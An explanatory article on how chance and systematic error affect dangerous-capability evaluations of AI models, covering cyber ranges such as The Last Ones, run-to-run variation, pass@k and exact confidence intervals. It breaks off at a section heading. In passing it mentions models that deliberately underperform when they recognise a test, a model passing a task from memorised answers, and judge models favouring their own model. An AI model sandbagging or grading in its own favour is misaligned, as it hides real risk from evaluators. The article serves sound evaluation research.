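# Randomness and chance in evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

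## What these evaluations measure and where chance enters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping people make biological or chemical weapons. In most, the model works on a task alone. Others are uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without AI help.

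Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base large parts of their safety plans on such tests, and governments run their own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assesses models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

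Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model or keep training it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that require the same abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can do them, the developer acts, for instance by holding it back until the risk is resolved. If it can't, the developer tends to assume the model is safe to release. Many developers have announced capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they will add safeguards or restrict a model.

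An evaluation gives a false negative when it misses a dangerous capability that a model has, which can lead to a harmful release. False positives also cause problems. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test puts needless limits on useful models and may lead people to distrust the evaluation when a real risk appears.

### One cyber evaluation, from task to score

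Gekker and colleagues show how to turn a worry into a test, using the example of an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. They first narrow the worry to one skill, moving from machine to machine inside a network. They then set a level for that skill, at which the system can write code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. Because the level is a probability, a single attempt cannot show whether a system has reached it.

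AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, followed the same stages. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cyber ranges are larger tasks that simulate whole networks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

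Chance is already present in the choice of tasks. AISI had two ranges. In this first test Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones but not the other, Cooling Tower, which is about industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of that range, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. Had Cooling Tower been the only range, AISI would have had no completed range to report at that point. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

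After choosing tasks, evaluators decide on the set-up, meaning everything they fix before a run: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and the scoring rule. The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one run. For The Last Ones, the budget was 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's closely similar protocol for seven benchmarks. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary, and the run continued. On the cyber tasks, the model was told whether it had finished but got no hints about partial progress.

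Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance on a task, and finding a good set-up takes experiment. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line, and picking the best of several answers. Chance affects both which ideas the team has and how well those ideas do in testing. If a team tries ten prompts a few times each, the apparent winner may owe its lead to lucky runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends tuning on one set of test items and reporting results on another. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the UK and the US. It formally excludes tests of agents that use tools over long tasks, though the Network expects much of it to apply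 to them. A single range, however, is hard to split into separate parts for tuning and reporting.

A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first prompt to the final score. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs at The Last Ones. The model took over the whole network in three of them and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The results differed even though the model, the network and the token budget were the same each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes such differences to hardware, randomness in the test environment, the evaluation procedure and the way models sample their answers.

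Scoring adds little or no randomness when a program checks for the right flag. It can add some when a second language model grades free-form answers, since the grader may score the same answer differently if run again.

Finally, the evaluators summarize the runs. Ten runs at The Last Ones can be accurately reported as "completed the range", "3 of 10" or "22 of 32 steps". For its capture-the-flag tasks, AISI also computes a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The upper end of the scale is based on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI accepts that a different set of long tasks might have raised or lowered the estimates.

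### Success probability

A model's success probability on a task, p, is the share of runs that would succeed if the model attempted the task under the same set-up without limit. Nobody can observe p directly, so evaluators estimate it from a count such as 3 successes in 10 runs. Each run is like one toss of a weighted coin, succeeding with probability p and failing with probability 1 - p. If p is 0.3, an evaluator who stopped after one run would have a 70% chance of reporting a failure.

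Repetition changes those odds in a way that is easy to work out. Suppose that n runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The chance that the first fails is 1 - p, the chance that the first two both fail is (1 - p) × (1 - p), and the chance that all n fail is (1 - p)^n. In every other case at least one run succeeds, so:

chance of at least one success in n runs = 1 - (1 - p)^n

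If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that five runs all fail is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, which leaves an 83% chance of seeing at least one success. With ten runs, that chance rises to about 97%. If p is only 0.05, ten runs have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success.

The formula also applies to attackers if failed attempts have no consequences. This is true on AISI's ranges, where nothing happens to a model that sets off a security alert. On a defended network, a clumsy first attempt might alert the defenders and lower the odds of the second succeeding. The runs would then no longer be independent, and 97% would be too high.

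Putting the average success rate for a whole suite of tasks into the formula is also a mistake. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. If p were 0.73 on every task, five runs at each would almost certainly solve nearly all of them. But if the model always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the rest, more runs would not solve any others. Real suites lie somewhere between. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models' results were fairly consistent when the same question was repeated, and most of the variation was between questions. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, their results were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions.

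Three successes in ten attempts give a natural estimate of 0.3 for p, but quite different values of p could easily have produced the same count. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. AISI acknowledges in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its samples are large enough to show that bigger token budgets help, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

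### Three classes of variation

The sources of variation fall into three classes, according to what an evaluator would have to do to see them.

The first is design-controlled variation, meaning differences in results caused by something the evaluator sets, such as the token budget. In AISI's study of larger budgets, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Such a change alters p itself, and an evaluator can measure the effect by varying one setting while holding the others fixed.

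Run-to-run variation is the difference between runs of the same model on the same task under the same set-up. Evaluators can measure it by repeating runs, which is why the International Network advises several trials per test item. Cost limits the number of repeats. At AISI's 50-million-token cap, a run cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most, but the total grows with the number of tasks and models. The dataset behind *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* contains 6,390 runs, which is only ten attempts by each of nine models at each of 71 tasks.

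Repeating the same tests can't reveal the third class, because the right task, prompt or target was never tried. A search-dependent discovery is one where a capability becomes known only because one of many attempts, prompts or targets happened to reveal it. Until then, the evaluator's records look the same as they would for a model without the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model trained partly on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that humans miss. An evaluator who hasn't thought of such a threat won't write a task to test for it.

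Uncontrolled variation consists of run-to-run variation and the luck of the search. The border between them is somewhat blurred. The probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour in one answer is called the elicitation probability, and it may be as low as one in a million. Repeating the query could in principle uncover such a rare behaviour, but ten runs per task almost certainly won't.

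### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A single genuine success, such as taking over a simulated network, shows that a model can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart call such a result a lower bound on what the model can do. This bound applies only to the task as tested. For example, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones, because AISI's test ranges had no active defenders.

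A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it was unlucky on that attempt even though p is well above zero. McFadyen and colleagues point out that it may also have run out of budget. It may have refused the request, misread the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Gekker and colleagues observe that under pass/fail scoring, a model that simulates 90% of a procedure correctly but makes an error at the last step scores zero.

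An older case that Barnett and Thiergart recount illustrates two of these explanations, a change of set-up and extra attempts. In CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the memory a program has set aside. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, which raised the rate to 71% on a single attempt. Allowing several attempts raised it to 100%.

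Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on capability. That seems right about the model as a whole, but repeated failures do limit p, the chance of success on each attempt, for one task under one set-up. If p were 0.3, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Repeated failures don't limit p under a better set-up that nobody tried. For misuse by humans, Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, but they think it very unlikely that current evaluations meet even this standard.

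### Chance and systematic error

Chance raises results in some runs and lowers them in others, so its effect on the average shrinks as runs accumulate. A systematic error pushes every run in the same direction, so more runs make the average more precise but don't remove the error.

AISI knowingly accepts one systematic error. It caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and it warns that the resulting figures understate what recent models can do. Other systematic errors inflate scores. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that "solved" a capture-the-flag task without opening the file it was supposed to examine. It wrote out a command and the expected output, including the correct flag, evidently from its training data. Repeating the task would not have corrected the error, because each run would still have measured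 memory. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms also causes a systematic error, since this lowers its score however often the evaluators repeat the run.

Whether a given cause counts as chance or as systematic error depends on what the evaluator repeats. An awkwardly worded prompt hurts performance in every run that uses it, so within that evaluation the error is systematic. If twenty teams each wrote their own prompt, the wording would vary by chance, and averaging across the teams would reduce its effect. The same holds for the choice of tasks. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, which describes only those questions, but an estimate of generalized accuracy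 needs a larger margin of error because the questions are only a sample of that population.

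## Why repeating the same test gives different results

AISI's ten runs of The Last Ones ended differently even though the set-up was the same. Some of that variation arises as the model generates text. More can come from the hardware that runs the model, the machine where its commands are carried out, and the second model that grades the answers, if there is one.

### Random choice of the next token

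A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(s_i / T) / (sum of exp(s_j / T) over all tokens j)

Here s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which the evaluator can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

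A lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's next token had a 49.75% probability of being "know" and a 43.91% probability of being "have", with every other token below 4%. If those are the probabilities at temperature 1, the software would choose "know" about half the time. At temperature 0.5, the split would be roughly 56% to 44%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing "know" approaches 100%, and at 0 the software always chooses the most probable token.

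When two runs differ by one word, that word seldom matters in itself, but it changes the probabilities for each later token, because the model computes them from all the text so far.

### Why temperature 0 does not make a model deterministic

The same prompt often produces different text even when there is no random draw. The main technical explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. The company's researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

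Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which it rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, rounding in this way.

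Yuan and colleagues attribute the change in order between identical requests to the parallel parts of a graphics chip, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical, bit for bit.

According to this explanation, the size of the batch varies. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size, to use the chip efficiently. The calculations for the same question can therefore be rounded differently depending on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

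The researchers tested this by rewriting the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for the model and software they used. The fix made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

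A rounding difference changes the text only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by about six percentage points under one hardware configuration, but under another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word.

One study ran four small open models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size to measure the effect on scores. For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations on AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set. For the two models that don't reason at length, the standard deviations stayed under 2 points on both tests. Reasoning models write more text and often have near-ties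 between their top two tokens, so their outputs have more chances to diverge. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared when the models ran with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

An evaluator who runs an open model on dedicated machines can hold all of this fixed, but that usually isn't possible when the model runs on a company's servers. In that case, a single run at temperature 0 is still only one sample from the results the model could produce.

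### How much whole-benchmark scores move

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much these differences affect scores, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue from an open-source software project. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether it has resolved the issue.

The team tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the setting its developers recommend. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

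Most published scores for this kind of test come from a single round. Within each configuration, the best of the ten rounds scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran one round before changing the model and one after could easily see a gain of 2 or 3 points by chance alone.

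The table gives the mean score over ten rounds and the standard deviation between rounds, in percentage points, as Bjarnason and colleagues report them.

| Model and scaffold | Mean, recommended temperature | Standard deviation | Mean, temperature 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
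| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. Variation increased in four of them, but each figure comes from only ten rounds, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chose this setting to get a repeatable result would have understated what the model can do without reducing the noise.

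The same data show how many rounds a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

rounds, where σ is the standard deviation between rounds. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 rounds per model. A 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds.

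Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for where two runs at the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. Runs generally first differed within about the first 1% of the text. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

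Most early differences must matter less than that one, since runs also diverge early on tasks that the model solves every time. The authors expect longer tasks to vary more because a small difference has more steps to grow. That is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Their scaffolds also kept the full history of each run, whereas AISI's replaced older text with the model's own summary, which can also differ between runs.

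The rules of a test can magnify an early difference. Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects, arranges its tasks in chains of 20, and a model that fails a task twice forfeits the rest of that chain. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) used the benchmark to test a tool that gives a coding model feedback after a failure. They switched the tool off for some kinds of project, so the evaluations with and without the tool had the same set-up for those projects, at temperature 0. The share of tasks solved still fell from 38% to 17% in one group of five projects and rose from 45% to 60% in another of three.

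On the projects where the tool was off, the model recovered from a first failure about equally often in both evaluations (46.2% and 45.9%). Yang and colleagues attribute the large swings to the stopping rule, because one unlucky failure near the start of a chain prevents everything after it. A simulated network attack probably has some of the same structure, since later steps build on earlier ones, but in AISI's ranges the model can keep trying until its token budget runs out.

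All of these agent results come from coding tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues tested only open models, so the size of the effect when a frontier model attempts a cyberattack or a biology task has to be inferred. The same mechanisms should apply, because frontier models also choose tokens one at a time and Thinking Machines expects nearly all hosted models to have the batching problem. But the amount of variation may differ. A stronger model that solves most of a benchmark every time will vary less on it, while a test that consists of one cyber range can't average out a bad run the way a 500-task benchmark can.

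### Scores for several attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Because runs differ, a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Both equal p when k is 1.

Evaluators estimate the two measures from m runs, of which c succeeded:

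pass@k = 1 - C(m - c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The number of runs m must be at least k. For a benchmark, evaluators compute these figures for each task and average them.

For example, 3 of AISI's 10 runs at The Last Ones succeeded. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 - 21/252, or about 92%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, because with only three successes, no group of five runs can contain only successes.

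Putting p = 0.3 straight into 1 - (1 - p)^5 gives only 83%, compared with 92% from counting groups of runs. The 0.3 is itself an estimate, and errors in it don't cancel out in the formula, so over many repetitions of the ten runs, the direct calculation comes out too low on average. Counting groups of runs removes that bias, but 92% is still a rough figure because it comes from only ten runs.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass@1 at 34.4%, pass@5 at 52.9% and pass^5 at 15.5%. If the model either always solved a task or never did, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The estimates fall between these extremes. On about 37% of the tasks (52.9 minus 15.5), five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. The share is about 27% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent,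 which scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the three measures.

Across the twelve configurations, the largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points. (The paper's introduction calls this the gap between the best and worst case, but the 37-point gap for DeepSWE-preview is already larger.)

The right measure for a danger test depends on the threat. pass@k fits an attacker who can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked. An attacker can easily tell when they have gained control of a server, but a flawed laboratory protocol may look as convincing to a novice as a sound one. In that case, extra attempts help the novice much less than pass@k suggests. pass^k fits a plan that fails unless every attempt succeeds, such as an attack on several sites at once.

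### Crashes, memory and the test environment

When a model uses tools, its results also depend on the computer where its commands run. Evaluators can remove some of this variation by starting every run from the same state. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks involve 23 business applications, locks the software versions and initial data and restores the applications to a set state before every task. Without this reset, a customer record that one run deleted would be missing in the next.

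Runs that start from the same state can still have different memory limits, which can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company noticed this problem while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

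Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed this amount but also enforced it as a hard limit, shutting down a task's container (the isolated environment in which it ran) as soon as it went over. A brief spike in memory use could therefore end a run that was going well. The leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed the limit temporarily.

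Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser limit, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

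Up to around three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate rose by only about 2 points, which was within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole gain. The model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for instance, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit.

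Before this experiment, a team that compared its scores with the leaderboard would have seen an unexplained difference of a few points. Once Anthropic varied the limit, the difference became design-controlled variation. Luck still affects whether a particular run hits the limit, but the evaluator controls how often that can happen, and has to choose a limit that suits the purpose of the test. A tight limit rewards economical solutions. Someone who wants to know what a well-equipped attacker could do with a model should set a generous limit, because a tight one could produce a false negative.

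Anthropic suggests setting the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately, and close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The effect went in the same direction across Anthropic's own models, though its size varied. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses, but it has not measured this effect. Running a test on several days would help average it out.

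### Graders that disagree

Many answers are too open-ended for a program to check. Shi and colleagues use fixed rules where they can and a language model to grade things like the quality of a report. They count a task as complete only if it passes every check, so an inconsistent grade on one check can change the result for the whole task.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the same pairs of coding sessions, with one session by each model in every pair. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons each judge picked its own model's session, and in only 5% each picked the other model's. If the judges had disagreed purely by chance, these two outcomes would have been about equally common. They disagreed most about how pleasant the session was for the user, the most subjective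 of the five qualities they judged.

Much of this disagreement is therefore bias, and marking the sessions again with the same judge would not remove it. Measuring a grader's randomness requires a different experiment, in which the same grader marks the same transcript several times.

Podivilov and colleagues, who work mainly at a company that makes a coding assistant, also repeated one whole evaluation five times with the same model, GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. About 60% of the variance came from the part of the score that programs check, so the main cause was that the model completed some tasks in one repetition but not in another. Most of the rest came from the language-model judge's scores, which also change when the model's work changes. The judge's own randomness is therefore probably a minor source of noise in this benchmark,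 but it could be a larger one in a test of dangerous capabilities where every answer is free text.

### Which tasks vary

The AgentLens benchmark has 32 cases, because it runs each of its 16 coding scenarios with both a neutral and a rude simulated user. Across five repetitions, GLM-5.1 passed the automatic checks every time on 15 cases, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. AgentLens describes these unstable cases as a small set, but they are half the benchmark. The repetitions used a mid-range model so that the variation would be visible, and a much stronger or weaker model would probably have had fewer unstable cases.

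Borderline tasks contribute most of the variance in the total because the variance of a single attempt is p × (1 - p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A task with p = 0.5 adds about five times as much variance as one with p = 0.05.

The results from Bjarnason and colleagues fit this pattern. If all 500 tasks had the same p of 0.344, and runs were independent, the scores of whole rounds would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym was 1.5. The same calculation overestimates the standard deviation for all twelve configurations, as expected if many tasks have a p close to 0 or 1 and add little noise.

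An evaluator with a limited budget can repeat the borderline tasks more often than the rest. But five runs are weak evidence that a task's result is stable. A model with an 80% chance of passing a task will pass five times in a row about a third of the time. A model with a 5% chance will fail five times in a row 77% of the time, so a dangerous task that it can occasionally complete may look like one that it can't do at all.

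## What a small number of runs and tasks can show

Evaluators often have to judge a dangerous capability from a few runs at one realistic task, as AISI did with The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. In May, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which completed the range in 1 of 10 runs, while the most capable models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 (CAISI, 2026).

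### Intervals for ten runs

If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k)

An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, uses this formula to find the values of p that fit the count reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is 6.7%, the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 65.2%, the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true p in at least 95% of repeated evaluations.

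| Result on The Last Ones | Model | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 to 30.8% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 | 0.3 to 44.5% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview (April), GPT-5.5 | 6.7 to 65.2% |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 26.2 to 87.8% |

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a model that completes the attack one time in fifteen, and also with one that completes it nearly two times in three. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview each succeeded three times in ten, but their true success probabilities could be far apart.

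A wide interval can still support a useful conclusion. Even if the success rate per attempt is only 6.7%, an attacker who can try ten times without consequence has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, so someone worried about patient attackers on undefended networks doesn't need to know whether the rate is 20% or 50%.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand. If p is 0.3 and a team stops at its first success, the success rate it reports (one divided by the number of runs) will average 52%. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. That is a sensible way to allocate runs, but when the results determine the number of runs, the interval has to account for the stopping rule.

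### Did the newer checkpoint improve?

Fisher's exact test compares two small counts. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, every way of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. The earlier checkpoint gets three successes or fewer in 31,060 of the 167,960 possible ways, or 18.5%. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this, so two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in 37% of such comparisons.

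Ten runs per checkpoint can detect only a very large difference, so a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. With the older checkpoint succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the true success probabilities were 30% and 60%, the test would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take between 40 and 50 runs per checkpoint. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400.

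*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian comparison for small samples. The method assumes at first that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each model, then updates on the results. For these two counts, it gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher p. This is compatible with the p-value, which is the probability that equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much. An improvement is more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

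Cooling Tower adds some evidence, since the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs and the earlier one never did. AISI doesn't say how many times the earlier checkpoint attempted it. If it made ten attempts, the test for this range alone gives a p-value of 0.21, and an exact test that combines both ranges gives about 0.07. AISI is probably right that the newer checkpoint is stronger, but the range results alone don't establish it firmly.

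The three completions prove that the newer checkpoint can complete Cooling Tower, but the earlier one may also have been able to. If its success probability had been 10% on each attempt, ten attempts would all have failed 35% of the time.

These calculations account only for chance on these ranges. AISI cautions that the ranges are undefended and so easier targets than many real networks. CAISI notes that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path, so there is certain to be a route for the model to find. The model also starts with access to the network, which has about 20 machines. Against a well-defended company, p could be far below the interval's lower bound of 6.7%, and more runs on the same range would not reveal this.

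### What zero successes rule out

Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its runs. To see what this rules out, find the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%. The table gives 30.8% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% at each end. Ten failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

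A simple approximation for larger n comes from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, or about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives 3% for 100 runs, which is almost exactly right, but 30% for ten runs, which is too high.

| Runs, all failures | Exact upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 41 | 7.0% |
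| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Some of AISI's earlier results came from even fewer runs. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 only five times with the full 100 million tokens, and the five failures rule out only values of p above 45%. The order in which models first complete a range also depends partly on luck. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and Opus 4.6 in 0 of 10, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much 21% of the time. If CAISI and AISI had stopped after five of their ten runs of Kimi K3, they would have had an even chance of missing its one success.

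Kimi K3 also had a zero on a larger test, ExploitBench. Each of its 41 tasks is based on a real vulnerability in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 samples, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

For 41 failures, the formula gives an upper limit of 7.0% on the average p over similar vulnerabilities, if the 41 are a fair sample of them. The limit doesn't apply to each task. Each task was sampled only once, and a single failure rules out only a p above 95% for that task, so Kimi K3 might have a good chance on one or two of them. The test is strong evidence that Kimi K3 is well behind the leading models, but much weaker evidence that it can't exploit any particular flaw.

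Ruling out a success probability of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Special methods can estimate lower rates with fewer runs, but they need stronger assumptions.

### Counting completed steps

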